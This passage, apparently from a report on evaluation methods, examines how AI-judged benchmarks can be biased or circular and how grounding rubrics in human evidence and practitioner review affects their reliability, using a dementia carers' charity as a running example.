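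These results are compatible with each model coming first on its own benchmark, because pairwise accuracy gives little weight to the top of a ranking. Twenty-two models form 231 pairs, and only ten of those pairs are among the top five. A benchmark could reverse the order of the top five and still have an accuracy of 0.957. If a model that should be fifth ranked itself first, four pairs would change and accuracy would fall by less than two percentage points.

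An accuracy of 0.857 means that the benchmark and the voters disagreed on 33 pairs of models. The top eight models form only 28 pairs, so the benchmark could have got every one of those wrong and still reached that accuracy. Mistakes are more likely between models of similar quality than between a strong model and a weak one. A reader choosing which of the top three models to buy therefore learns little from overall accuracy. Xu and colleagues tested exactly that kind of comparison.

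Automatic and human judges can also agree on how models rank while disagreeing about individual answers. Dietz and colleagues cite chatbot research in which automatic scores ranked the systems perfectly but had correlations of only 0.12 to 0.61 with human ratings of single replies. Errors in single scores can cancel out over hundreds of answers. This is enough to rank models on a leaderboard, but the charity may also want to know whether a particular reply about sedatives was safe.

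### When developers use the judge to improve their models

A model can benefit from a judge's bias even if the two are unrelated. Suppose the developer of model C uses model A to score ten versions of C and releases the one with the highest score. If the charity then uses A as its judge, C will score well partly because its developer selected it using A's scores. Training a model directly on A's verdicts would have a stronger effect. The charity would see no obvious conflict, because A and C come from unrelated companies.

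Dietz and colleagues simulated an extreme version of this loop, using Umbrela both to re-sort search systems' results and to score them. The simulation covered the top 60 entries in the competition. They measured agreement with human assessors by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Systems compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in opposite orders |
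|---|---|---|
| 60 original entries | 0.84 | 8% |
| The same entries, re-sorted by Umbrela | 0.63 | 18% |
| Top 20 after re-sorting | 0.44 | 28% |

Umbrela was a decent substitute for human judges on the original entries. It became much less reliable once the systems had used its judgements, and it was least reliable for the leading systems, where a researcher with a new method most needs to show an improvement.

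The last row probably overstates the effect. The best systems are close in quality, so agreement would be lower among them even without circularity, and the paper gives no figure for the top 20 original entries for comparison. The simulation is also harsher than ordinary development, because it sorted the results by the same labels it later used to score them. A developer who tunes a model on one set of questions can't do that when the model is tested on a new set.

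A few of the original entries already used methods taken from language-model evaluators. One of them scored 0.81 with Umbrela's labels and 0.63 with human labels. A single system is weak evidence, but its developers had built it for the competition, not for the simulation.

Keeping the rubric secret may not prevent the problem. Dietz and colleagues warn that a secret offers no protection if a language model can predict it. Model A's rubric for the night-waking scenario lists the criteria A generated for a good answer. C's developer could prompt A for such a list and get much the same criteria. Dietz and colleagues suggest testing for this by replacing the secret with a model's prediction of it and checking whether the ranking changes.

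### Errors that all the models share

Self-preference and tuning to the judge help some candidates more than others, so a different judge might expose them. Shared errors raise every score, and they can also combine. Suppose the rubric for the carers' benchmark lacks the fifth criterion, and the judge overlooks 40% of the failures on the other four. The missing criterion alone would give A 75, B 70 and C 65. The lenient judge would raise those scores to 85, 82 and 79. The advisers would have given 62, 66 and 56. All three models therefore pass the 70-point threshold comfortably when none should, and A ranks first instead of B.

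A Polish legal exam shows how lenient an AI judge can be. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the exam that lawyers take to join the National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates read the facts of a case and draft a judgment. The official committee marked the models' scripts out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. GPT-4o then marked the same scripts, using criteria based on the committee's documents and with access to the correct legal analysis.

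| Candidate | Committee | GPT-4o | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 51 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 77 |

The committee failed all three models, but GPT-4o's scores were well above the pass mark and averaged about 63 points higher than the committee's. The gap between the best and worst scripts also shrank from 29 points to five under GPT-4o, although the committee thought Bielik, a small Polish model, had written little more than an outline.

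The two sets of marks were close on style and language, where GPT-4o gave each script eight points out of ten and the committee gave seven, seven and three. They differed most on the use of legal provisions. GPT-4o gave every script 28 points out of 30 for this, and the committee gave every script zero because the scripts cited irrelevant provisions and some that do not exist. According to Karp and colleagues, even the committee at first thought the judgments looked convincing and found the faults only on closer reading.

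The most likely explanation for these marks is that the candidates wrote fluent legal prose that got the law wrong, and the judge gave credit for the prose. Preference for a related model can't explain the marks, because GPT-4.1, from the same developer as the judge, gained the least. AI-drafted criteria can't explain them either, because the examiners supplied both the criteria and the case.

This is a very small test, with three scripts, one case and one judge, and GPT-4o was already an old model. The committee may also have known it was marking AI work, which could have made it stricter. Above all, GPT-4o marked no scripts by human candidates, so nobody can tell whether it marks everyone generously or only writing that resembles its own. Still, a difference of 51 points is far too large to be explained by a strict committee alone.

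A panel of judges from different developers would have been more likely to notice the bad law if its members rarely made the same mistakes. Suppose two judges each overlook 20% of faults. If their mistakes were independent, both would overlook a given fault 4% of the time. With the average correlation of 0.21 that Hossain, Yousefi and Lim measured between judges' errors, this would rise to 7.4%. Adding more judges soon stops helping, because at that correlation even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

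*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even across developers, so using better judges may help less than their accuracy suggests.

A low correlation would not rule out the kind of leniency that GPT-4o showed. Correlation, as usually calculated, measures whether two judges' errors rise and fall together from one answer to the next, and the average size of those errors does not affect it. Ten judges could each add about 60 points to every answer's score, and the correlation between their errors could still be close to zero.

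## Grounding scenarios and criteria in human evidence

The charity can guard against errors that the models share by giving model A human evidence to draft from, such as real questions, case records, interviews, incident reports or professional standards.

From this material, the charity extracts the situations people were in and the conduct a good answer should show. Model A turns these extracts into scenarios and criteria, and the charity keeps a link from each scenario and criterion to its source passage.

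### One criterion and where it came from

The table follows one criterion back to its sources. The call and the standard are both invented.

| Stage | What the charity keeps on file |
|---|---|
| Helpline record, call 2107 | A daughter looks after her father, who has dementia. He gets up four or five times a night, and she has hurt her back lifting him. She asks how to keep him in bed. |
| Practice standard, paragraph 4.2 | Advisers must ask every caller whether they can carry on, and tell them where to get help for themselves. |
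| Extracted situation | An injured, exhausted carer asks only about the person she cares for. |
| Expected conduct | Raise the carer's own situation, even though she hasn't. |
| Scenario drafted by A | The daughter's message about her father's nights |
| Criterion drafted by A | The answer asks whether she can go on like this and tells her where she can get help for herself. |

This is the fifth criterion, which A left out when it had only the scenario. The call alone could not have supplied it, because a call record shows what a carer asked and what one adviser replied, and that reply may have been poor. The charity therefore takes the situation from the call and the expected conduct from the standard.

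An adviser who doubts the criterion can read paragraph 4.2 and decide whether it supports the criterion. If the charity rewrites the paragraph next year, it can find every criterion that depends on the old wording. Both uses require a link to the exact passage and edition, because the title of a 60-page document doesn't show where to look.

The links can also be used to find gaps in the rubrics. If the standard has a paragraph on medication and none of the 200 rubrics links to it, A has probably missed something. Zhang and colleagues needed a complete human rubric to measure what a draft left out, but this cruder check needs only a list of the standard's paragraphs.

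### HealthBench

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, uses physicians' criteria to assess conversations between a model and either a member of the public or a clinician. Many of these conversations did not come from real patients. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that they came from synthetic generation and adversarial testing, in which people try to get bad answers from a model. Neither method records what patients ordinarily ask.

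The criteria are much better anchored. *TheraAgent* (2026), a treatment-planning paper that uses the benchmark, reports that 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries contributed over a year, and that licensed physicians wrote criteria to fit each conversation. Pombal and colleagues count 48,562 different criteria. Each has a weight that the judge doesn't see. Some weights are negative, so an answer that meets those criteria loses points. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. If three good features are worth 10, 6 and 4 points and a dangerous one is worth −8, an answer with the first two good features and the dangerous one scores 8 out of 20, or 40%.

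The judge is a model, which the blogger ashyadav (2025) identifies in *OpenAI Healthbench* as OpenAI's GPT-4.1. OpenAI therefore built the benchmark and supplied the judge, and it also develops models that other researchers test on it, so it matters whether physicians would have reached the same verdicts as the judge.

HealthBench includes a meta-evaluation set for comparing a judge's verdicts with those of physicians. Pombal and colleagues used it to test five judges from different developers. All five scored above 0.6, where 1 would be perfect, which was within the range HealthBench reported for solid judges. Scores at that level still allow a lot of disagreement. The comparison also tests only the judging, since a judge can apply a criterion exactly as a physician would even in a conversation that no patient would have.

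Two smaller sets came out with the original. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a "Consensus" set, which keeps only highly validated criteria, and a "Hard" set of 1,000 difficult cases. The Consensus set covers less, but its criteria are more trustworthy. The Hard set makes it easier to tell strong models apart but doesn't make the conversations more realistic.

HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026, changes the scenarios by using conversations written by physicians, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, an article in the trade publication Becker's. *InclusionMed* (2026), which includes the benchmark in a larger collection, reports that the benchmark has 525 cases, each with its own physician-developed rubric. The scoring also adjusts for answer length, which addresses AI judges' tendency to score long answers higher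 but can't show whether their other verdicts match those of physicians.

Physicians may have written the criteria, but OpenAI chose the cases. According to slides by chukwumaonyeije (2026), the 525 cases came from 15,079 candidates, at least three physicians adjudicated each one, and the developers raised the share of difficult cases about 3.5 times. A score on this benchmark is therefore a poor estimate of how well a model handles a typical clinician's question. The same caution applies to OpenAI's claim, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, that GPT-5.4 beat physicians who had unlimited time and internet access.

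### Questions that clinicians really asked

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) built the Real-POCQi dataset from questions that US physicians had typed into OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. Ansari and colleagues measured self-preference on 620 questions from this dataset.

The questions come from the more than seven million that physicians submitted during one week in June 2026. Feng and colleagues excluded follow-up questions, questions in other languages, anything that might identify a patient, and tasks such as translation. They then sampled 100 questions from each of 36 specialties, half of them with information about a patient. Of these 3,600 questions, only the 620 that received at least one physician's rating entered the benchmark. Ratings were scarce because only 149 of the 12,000 physicians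 invited completed the survey.

Physicians compared two answers to a question in their own specialty, without seeing the models' names, and said which was better on accuracy, usefulness and three other qualities. There were therefore no criteria for a model to draft. Feng and colleagues argue that a fixed rubric presupposes what makes an answer good, whereas a specialist can respond to the case. They acknowledge that such a benchmark is hard to keep current because each new model needs a new round of physicians' ratings.

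Real questions don't make an AI judge reliable either. When a jury of models judged the same pairs of answers as the physicians, its ranking of the systems had an average correlation of −0.067 with theirs. This figure is rough because there were only four systems to rank. The models usually agreed with the physicians about which system was best.

The more serious worry is the source of the questions. OpenEvidence supplied them, sent out the survey and was one of the four systems tested. It won, and on accuracy the share of comparisons it won exceeded the share it lost by 24.7 percentage points. On questions from HealthBench, the margin was 14.1 points. A tool that does especially well on its own users' questions would show such a drop, although there were only 187 HealthBench questions and some of the difference may be chance. OpenEvidence led on both sets, so an advantage on its own users'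 questions can't fully explain its lead.

Feng and colleagues also discuss a study with the opposite result. Its questions came from a version of ChatGPT used within an organisation, and general-purpose models did better on several measures than specialised tools, including OpenEvidence. The two studies also differed in their raters and scoring methods, so it is unclear how much of the reversal is due to the questions. But clinicians may well take different problems to different tools. If so, two sets of genuine questions can favour different candidates, and the charity should be wary of taking all its scenarios from people who already use model A.

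### Teaching cases that come with their own criteria

Unlike most real questions, teaching cases usually include a description of what a good answer would contain. Medical schools train actors, known as standardised patients, to play the same case consistently while an examiner marks the student against a checklist. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Dynamic Clinical Decision-Making with Standardized Patient Cases* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) turns cases of this kind from MedEdPORTAL, an open repository of peer-reviewed teaching materials, into a benchmark called MedSP1000.

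GPT-5.5, working through OpenAI's Codex agent, did most of the conversion. It read 1,017 articles, judged 613 suitable for a text simulation and split these into 1,638 cases. For each case, it copied the source text into separate folders for the candidate, the simulated patient, the controller that supplies test results, and the judge. It then deleted from each folder whatever that role shouldn't see. Because GPT-5.5 could delete text but not rewrite it, every remaining sentence can be traced to the original. It also copied the educators' scoring points word for word, which produced 24,602 criteria.

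This restriction is much tighter than asking a model to base its criteria on a document. The restriction matters because GPT-5.5 was also a candidate and came first, completing 60.4% of the criteria. GPT-5.5 had little opportunity to write its own habits into the rubrics, but it did choose which articles to use and which passages to cut.

Twelve clinicians checked 100 of the finished cases against their sources, rated their quality at an average of 4.78 out of 5, and corrected the errors they found. GPT-5.5 still came first on the corrected cases, leading the best specialised medical model by 15.4 points, compared with 20.4 on the full benchmark. A hundred cases could easily differ from the rest by that much, so the smaller lead is only weak evidence that the conversion had helped GPT-5.5. Because the clinicians reviewed only finished cases, they couldn't judge whether the other 404 articles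 should have been rejected.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that teaching cases are idealised. A case written to teach thrombolysis contains the facts a student needs for that lesson, which may be missing in a real emergency.

The human criteria can also get lost when others reuse the cases. Ansari and colleagues used 200 of these cases to study self-preference, but they left out the evaluator's materials and had their judges mark the conversations under five broad headings. That suited a study of judges, but a developer who reused the scenarios this way to compare candidates would have human situations without the educators' criteria.

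### Drafting from documents

The charity may have leaflets and guidelines but few usable records. *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that turns any collection of documents into a test. The tool splits each document into passages and gives several models one passage at a time, along with a summary of the whole document. The models write questions and answers, and must quote the words that support each answer. The tool then removes questions with poor quotations and merges near-duplicates.

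Twenty trained annotators checked about 2,000 of the questions, three to each question, and found roughly 85% valid, meaning clear, sensible and answerable from the source. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 96%, but its questions were less varied and often routine. Qwen2.5 32B wrote some of the most varied questions, though somewhat fewer of them were valid. A developer who picks a drafting model on validity alone may therefore get a narrow test.

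Shashidhar and colleagues also had the tool recreate seven subjects from MMLU, an established multiple-choice test, using a few Wikipedia pages for each. This cost less than $15 in total. Eight models ranked in the same order on the new questions as on the originals.

That is a good result for $15, but it means less if the eight models differ widely in ability. The new questions were also harder, so a pass mark from the original test would not apply to them. Most importantly, an encyclopedia page can settle a question about anatomy, but deciding whether an adviser should ask an exhausted daughter about herself requires a document on how people should act, such as a professional standard.

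### Whether grounding prevents circularity

Letting model A compete may be unsafe even if it derives its criteria from the charity's own documents. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Its tool drafts criteria for marking long reports that AI systems write from news articles in several languages. Each criterion is a question with accepted answers, and the judge checks whether the report answers it.

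The drafting model summarises each relevant article and writes up to six questions from the summary. The tool merges equivalent questions, removes implausible answers and keeps the best 20 questions per topic. A program trained to distinguish human-written questions from rejected drafts then makes the final choice, so people influence this stage too.

Li, Liu and colleagues tested the tool on 59 entries to a 2025 competition. Ten used Crucible, a report-writing system that drafts questions of this kind for itself and then answers them. These ten ran on Llama, so the researchers compared criteria drafted by Llama with criteria drafted by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models worked from the articles, and the judge was the same throughout. The table gives the agreement between rankings as Kendall's tau.

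| Who drafted the criteria | Against human criteria with the same AI judge | Against fully human scoring | Against fully human scoring, with top ranks counting more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.734 | 0.505 | 0.383 |
| Llama | 0.319 | 0.505 | 0.287 |
| People | – | 0.578 | 0.589 |

Under Llama's criteria, the ten Llama-based entries formed a cluster with greatly inflated scores. No such cluster appeared under Claude's criteria, even though Llama still made minor edits to the questions Claude had written. Li, Liu and colleagues expect that a Claude version of Crucible would produce a similar cluster under Claude's criteria.

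They credit the combination of grounding and a different model family for the better result. But Llama's criteria were grounded in the same articles and the inflation still occurred, so grounding alone wasn't enough. Every version used the articles, so the experiment can't show how much grounding helped. The inflation probably occurred because the articles contain far more facts than 20 questions can cover. The drafting model has to select which facts to ask about, and a report writer built on the same model will tend to select the same ones.

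In the Llama row, agreement with fully human scoring was no worse than Claude's unless the top ranks counted for more. Llama may also have been a weaker drafter, since its questions were less tailored to the person requesting the report. When the researchers kept only one entry from each team, Llama's agreement with the human criteria rose to 0.485, still well below Claude's 0.748. Circularity is a good explanation for the cluster, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two drafters.

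For the charity, the safer arrangement is to have a model from outside the candidates' families draft from the helpline records.

### Missing, conflicting and outdated evidence

Helpline records cover only the people who called. They may leave out carers who work nights, speak little English or don't think of themselves as carers, as well as accidents that families were too ashamed to report. A benchmark drawn from 10,000 calls would have the same gaps as one drawn from 200, but people would trust it more. The charity could interview carers who have never used the service and compare their problems with those in the records.

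Its own filters can widen the gaps. To protect callers, it might drop every record with details that could identify a family, but those records often describe the most unusual cases. Leaving out follow-up calls, as Feng and colleagues left out follow-up questions, would remove the carers who weren't helped by the first answer they got.

Standards raise a different problem, because they can disagree with each other or go out of date. In one of the MedSP1000 stroke cases, GPT-5.5 lost a point for giving 20 mg of a blood-pressure drug where the criterion required 10 mg, which Liang and colleagues describe as the dose the guideline requires. If a hospital's current protocol also allowed 20 mg, the criterion would mark acceptable care as a failure, even though it could be traced fully to the teaching case.

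An old leaflet in the charity's files might recommend bed rails for someone who gets up at night, while newer guidance warns that a confused person may climb over them and fall. Given both, model A could follow either or blend them into a criterion that neither supports. The charity has to decide which source takes priority before A starts drafting, and set a date to review that decision.

### How a faithful link can mislead

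Even with good evidence, the drafting model can reintroduce its own style and assumptions when it rewrites the material. The daughter may have told the helpline, "he's up all night again and my back's gone, what do I do". Model A might turn this into a tidy paragraph asking for strategies to manage night-time wandering. The link to call 2107 would still be accurate, but the message would omit the back injury and sound like Model A's writing. Xu and colleagues found that a model can have an advantage on text it wrote, and some of that advantage could return here.

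Real-POCQi carries a small version of this risk. Claude Opus 4.6 lightly rewrote every question to remove identifying details, and Claude Opus 4.8 was one of the systems tested. Physicians preferred Opus 4.8's answers on accuracy about as often as its rivals', so the rewriting gave it no obvious advantage. Knowing for certain would require comparing its results on the original and rewritten questions, which privacy rules may prevent. The charity could avoid most of the problem by having a person remove the names and leave the caller's other words unchanged.

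A correct quotation also doesn't prove that a criterion follows from it. Shashidhar and colleagues compare each quotation with the source character by character, score the similarity on a scale up to 1, and keep a question if its quotations average more than 0.85. A question with three exact quotations and one that scores 0.5 would average 0.875 and be kept. More importantly, the comparison shows only that the words appear in the source. The annotators had to judge whether those words supported the answer.

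In the carers' benchmark, A might quote paragraph 4.2 exactly and attach it to a criterion requiring the answer to tell the daughter to arrange respite care within a week. The paragraph contains nothing about respite care or a one-week deadline. Text-matching software would accept the link, and a judge would then penalise every answer that sensibly asked the daughter what help she wanted. Someone who knows the work has to read the paragraph and the criterion side by side to catch the mistake.

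## What practitioner review of AI drafts can and cannot correct

An adviser can tell within a minute whether the daughter's message sounds like a real call. It takes her longer to decide whether each criterion is right, because she has to compare it with the practice standard and her own experience. Noticing a missing criterion is hardest, because there is nothing in the draft for her to disagree with. She could approve the night-waking scenario and all four of model A's criteria without realising there should be a fifth.

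### A review from start to finish

The charity starts by recruiting reviewers. People who answer the helpline know what callers ask, and carers would notice other things. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such services to write criteria for AI answers. The professionals drew on their field's standards, such as how much fibre a breakfast cereal should contain, while the service users cared more about plain language and layout.

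Reviewers need a briefing. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), which follows a team building an educational chatbot, describes a briefing that covered the project's goals, the purpose of the criteria and the plan to have a model apply them. A reviewer who knows about that plan has a reason to write criteria that a model can apply without medical knowledge.

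Each adviser first sees only the scenario and its source passages, and writes down what a good answer must contain. She then opens model A's draft. She accepts, edits or rejects each criterion, gives a reason for every change, and adds anything on her own list that the draft lacks. In *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level tasks, experts instead start from a model's draft, develop it into 15 to 40 weighted criteria for most tasks, and pass the result to at least one other expert in the same field.

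Two advisers should review each scenario separately, so the charity can see where they differ before they talk. If one wants the answer to recommend respite care and the other doesn't, a third adviser can check what the standard requires. If the standard doesn't cover the point, the charity could keep only criteria that both support, as the reviewers for *RubricBench* did. That rule removes personal preferences, but also any good criterion that only one adviser thought of.

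### What reviewers changed in 50 drafts

In a study at Google, *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft a rubric for each of 50 software bugs, stating what a valid fix must do. One developer edited each draft and recorded the reasons, and another confirmed the edits.

The developers changed 44 of the 50 drafts. They deleted material from 39, modified material in 14 and added material to only three. The median edit was 14% of the draft's length. In 31 drafts, they removed needless requirements, such as a rule that changes must be minimal. Ten drafts were too close to the one correct fix that Gemini had seen and would have failed other valid fixes. Nine contained factual errors, such as a wrong diagnosis of the bug.

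Gemini then judged 115 attempted fixes with each version of the rubrics, and three developers labelled the same fixes as valid or invalid. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Measure | Draft rubrics | Reviewed rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Share of valid fixes that the judge accepted | 66% | 93% |
| Share of accepted fixes that were valid | 60% | 65% |
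| Agreement with the developers (kappa) | 0.38 | 0.57 |

This is good evidence that review helps, but the benefit is probably smaller than it looks. The developers used the reviewed rubrics when they labelled the fixes, so a judge with the same rubrics was more likely to agree with them.

The three additions are harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues take them as a sign that the drafts were too wordy, not incomplete, which is plausible because Gemini had seen a correct fix for every bug. But people who work from a draft may fail to notice what it lacks. The study didn't compare the reviewed rubrics with rubrics that developers had written without a draft, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. When Zhang and colleagues made such a comparison, even the best drafting method missed nearly half of the human criteria, but its drafter had no correct answer to work from.

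### Workers and a judge rate workplace risks

Some reviews ask practitioners only for ratings. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini draft 8,356 scenarios about what could go wrong when AI agents take on or assist with particular job tasks. They had 45 workers in ten occupations rate scenarios about their own jobs from 1 to 5 on ten qualities. Gemini 3 Flash, which is from a different model family than GPT-4o mini, rated all 8,356.

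The paper reports that workers rated 450 scenarios, but its method implies about 100. The researchers sampled ten scenarios per occupation, and every worker in an occupation rated the same ten, so 450 is the number of ratings. The table gives the average scores for six of the qualities.

| Quality | Workers | Judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 4.03 | 4.81 | +0.78 |
| Connection to the job task | 3.94 | 4.60 | +0.66 |
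| Usefulness | 3.70 | 3.38 | −0.32 |
| Actionability | 3.62 | 3.37 | −0.25 |
| Originality | 2.96 | 1.80 | −1.16 |
| Rarity | 3.00 | 1.28 | −1.72 |

A developer who replaced the workers with this judge would have a weak filter for realism. Because the judge's plausibility scores average 4.81, it can have rated at most 9.5% of the scenarios 3 or lower. The workers' average is consistent with up to 48%.

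The judge would also be a poor guide to originality. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that it recognised patterns from the vast amount of text it was trained on. A risk that is familiar from that text can still be new to the charity's advisers. If the charity dropped every scenario the judge rated unoriginal, it might lose the ones its advisers would learn most from.

The judge scored some qualities higher than the workers did and others lower, so no single adjustment would bring its scores into line with theirs. Adjusting each quality separately would correct the averages, but to replace the workers, the judge would also have to pick out the same weak scenarios they do. The paper compares only averages, and those come from different sets of scenarios.

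A second model, GPT-4o, re-rated 370 scenarios for plausibility and put 98.9% of them in the same broad band (positive, neutral or negative) as Gemini. This agreement is weak evidence that the ratings are accurate, because two models that rate almost everything as plausible will nearly always agree.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a better basis for replacing people with an AI judge. If the charity has only one expert adviser, it can have her, a few non-experts and the judge rate the same scenarios. The test then checks whether the judge's ratings are closer to the expert's than the non-experts' ratings are.

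The workers also had no chance to edit, reject or add scenarios, so their ratings can't show whether the set was complete. La Malfa and colleagues found a gap by adding 222 workplace incidents from public databases and 11 documented agent failures. Some of the incidents involved geopolitical and security risks, a category that included none of the 8,356 drafted scenarios. More ratings of the same drafts would not have exposed this gap, which may have arisen because the drafting prompt dealt with one job task at a time.

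### The pull of the draft

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect on people reviewing a model's suggestions, in a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, workers labelled 200 excerpts from community discussions about COVID-19 and vaccination with whichever of 20 themes applied, and five people labelled each excerpt. One group worked unaided, and three others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

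| Measure | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five workers chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's accuracy, with the workers' labels as the answer key (F1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses labels or adds extra ones. GPT-4's score rose by 0.32, to 0.79, in the group that saw plain-text suggestions. Its labels were the same, but the people who supplied the answer key had seen them. A repeat with Llama 3.1 gave a similar rise, from 0.44 to 0.79. The number of excerpts for one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from four to 19.

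The suggestions made people more confident but no faster. An extra question about the quality of the suggestions may account for some of the added time.

The second row of the table matters for any benchmark that cites agreement between its reviewers. Five people who see the same draft agree more often because they share a starting point, so their agreement is weak evidence that the draft is right.

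The experiment doesn't show that the unaided labels were better, since GPT-4 may have spotted themes that the crowd workers missed. Schroeder and colleagues also caution that experts might resist suggestions more than crowd workers do. The Google developers cut material from 39 of 50 drafts, so they didn't accept everything they saw. But to cut a criterion, a reviewer only has to disagree with something on the page, so these deletions are weak evidence of whether the developers would have noticed an omission.

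An AI judge used in place of the reviewers could be open to the same influence. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested this by showing AI judges a random score below the pass mark as if it came from an earlier evaluation, and concluded that such scores compromise the judges' independence.

The charity could measure how much the AI drafts sway its own advisers by planting errors. It might remove an essential criterion from 20 drafts and insert a plausible but wrong one into 20 others. If the advisers delete 16 of the wrong criteria but restore only five of the missing ones, the charity can rely on them to remove wrong criteria much more than to notice missing ones.

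### Criteria that change after people read answers

Even an adviser who writes her own criteria first may want to change them once she reads some answers. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine practitioners build checks for a model that picked out well-known people and things from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad answer they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, first failed any answer containing an item that wasn't a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns.

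New criteria of this kind can be valuable, because nobody foresees every mistake. One dietitian in Szymanski and colleagues' study ruled out the paleo diet only after a model had recommended it. Relaxing a criterion because models keep failing it is more worrying, since the models' performance then helps set the standard used to measure them.

Reading answers can also change what people pay attention to. Before the dietitians saw any answers, none of their criteria were about whether an answer was easy to understand. Afterwards, they wrote or revised an average of 4.2 such criteria each, while their average number of criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. They may have covered that subject already. But the fifth criterion in the carers' rubric also requires a question that models seldom ask, and an adviser who began by reading the models' answers might never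 have thought of it.

Polished answers can mislead people too. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers over two rounds became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate. They gave one answer mostly positive marks for its length and apparent effort, despite its factual problems.

Drift isn't inevitable, since experts in the educational chatbot project made no major changes to the structure of their criteria after using the chatbot. The developers' way of choosing criteria could have had more effect. Their technical lead described testing criteria to see which ones gave different scores to different models. A criterion that every model fails gives them all the same score, so a team that selects criteria this way would discard its best evidence of a shared weakness.

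The case is stronger for writing criteria before reading answers and then allowing limited changes. The charity could save the first version, show the advisers answers from models it isn't testing, and let them add criteria for failures they hadn't foreseen. It should not let them relax a criterion just because models fail it. Publishing scores under both versions would show whether the changes altered the ranking.

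Advisers' standards may also shift between sessions. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), scientists rated the same human-written research idea in two sessions, so a consistent change in its ratings would suggest that their standards had changed. The same check would suit the charity.

### What each method costs and catches

*Rubricon* (2026), which presents a tool for drafting rubrics, recommends that experts always review the drafts and claims that this still saves an enormous amount of time compared with writing from scratch. That may be true, but Shi and colleagues had not yet measured how much time their own method saved, and the crowd workers saved no time.

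Writing criteria from scratch may not take very long either. The participants in Szymanski and colleagues' study took about ten minutes per scenario to write criteria, and another 15 to read three answers and revise. At ten minutes each, an adviser could write criteria for all 200 of the charity's scenarios in about 33 hours. Starting from drafts makes much more sense for a benchmark the size of HealthBench, which has thousands of conversations.

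Independent writing also has a weakness, because experts often want different things. In a preliminary study by Shi and colleagues, three developers wrote separate rubrics for five bugs and used them to judge 52 fixes. Their agreement (kappa) was only 0.31, compared with 0.53 to 0.84 when two developers used the same rubric. Someone therefore has to merge the separate versions, which takes time but also reveals real disagreements.

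The table sets out what each method is likely to catch, judging from these studies.

| Problem | Reviewing a draft | Writing criteria first, then reading the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic scenario | Likely to catch it | Likely to catch it |
| Wrong or needless criterion | Often catches it | Often catches it |
| Missing criterion | Easily overlooks it | Catches it if any writer thinks of it |
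| Good criterion that practitioners wouldn't think of | The draft may supply it | The draft may supply it |
| Gap that practitioners and the model share | Misses it | Misses it |

The charity could combine the two methods. Two advisers would write criteria independently for a random 40 of the 200 scenarios, which would take about 13 hours in total, and review drafts for the rest. Comparing the two kinds of rubric on those 40 scenarios would show how much the reviews tend to miss.

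Another option is to have the model comment on the adviser's work. In *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026), a person writes a rubric and a model assesses it against a second rubric that describes good rubrics. In an experiment with 36 people, this led to better rubrics than the alternatives, although the scoring relied mainly on a model. Having the person write first reduces anchoring. The model can flag vague criteria, but its comments may not reflect what the charity's practice standard requires.

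If advisers have very little time, the charity has to choose which items they see. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses disagreement between models to decide where two experts should focus as they help revise instructions for labelling tutoring sessions. In one version each expert answered 36 questions, and in another each labelled 60 remarks and gave reasons. Looking for disagreement is a sensible way to find difficult items, but it can't reveal a criterion that every model leaves out, so the advisers should also see a random sample.

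### What "reviewed by practitioners" should tell a reader

A benchmark described as practitioner-reviewed should come with details of who the reviewers were, how many items they saw and what they changed. The Google and workplace studies show how much these details can vary.

| What to report | Google's rubrics | Workplace scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reviewers | 6, all authors of the paper | 45 |
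| Expertise | Software developers | Workers whose stated job matched the scenario |
| Share of items reviewed | 50 of 50 | About 100 of 8,356 |
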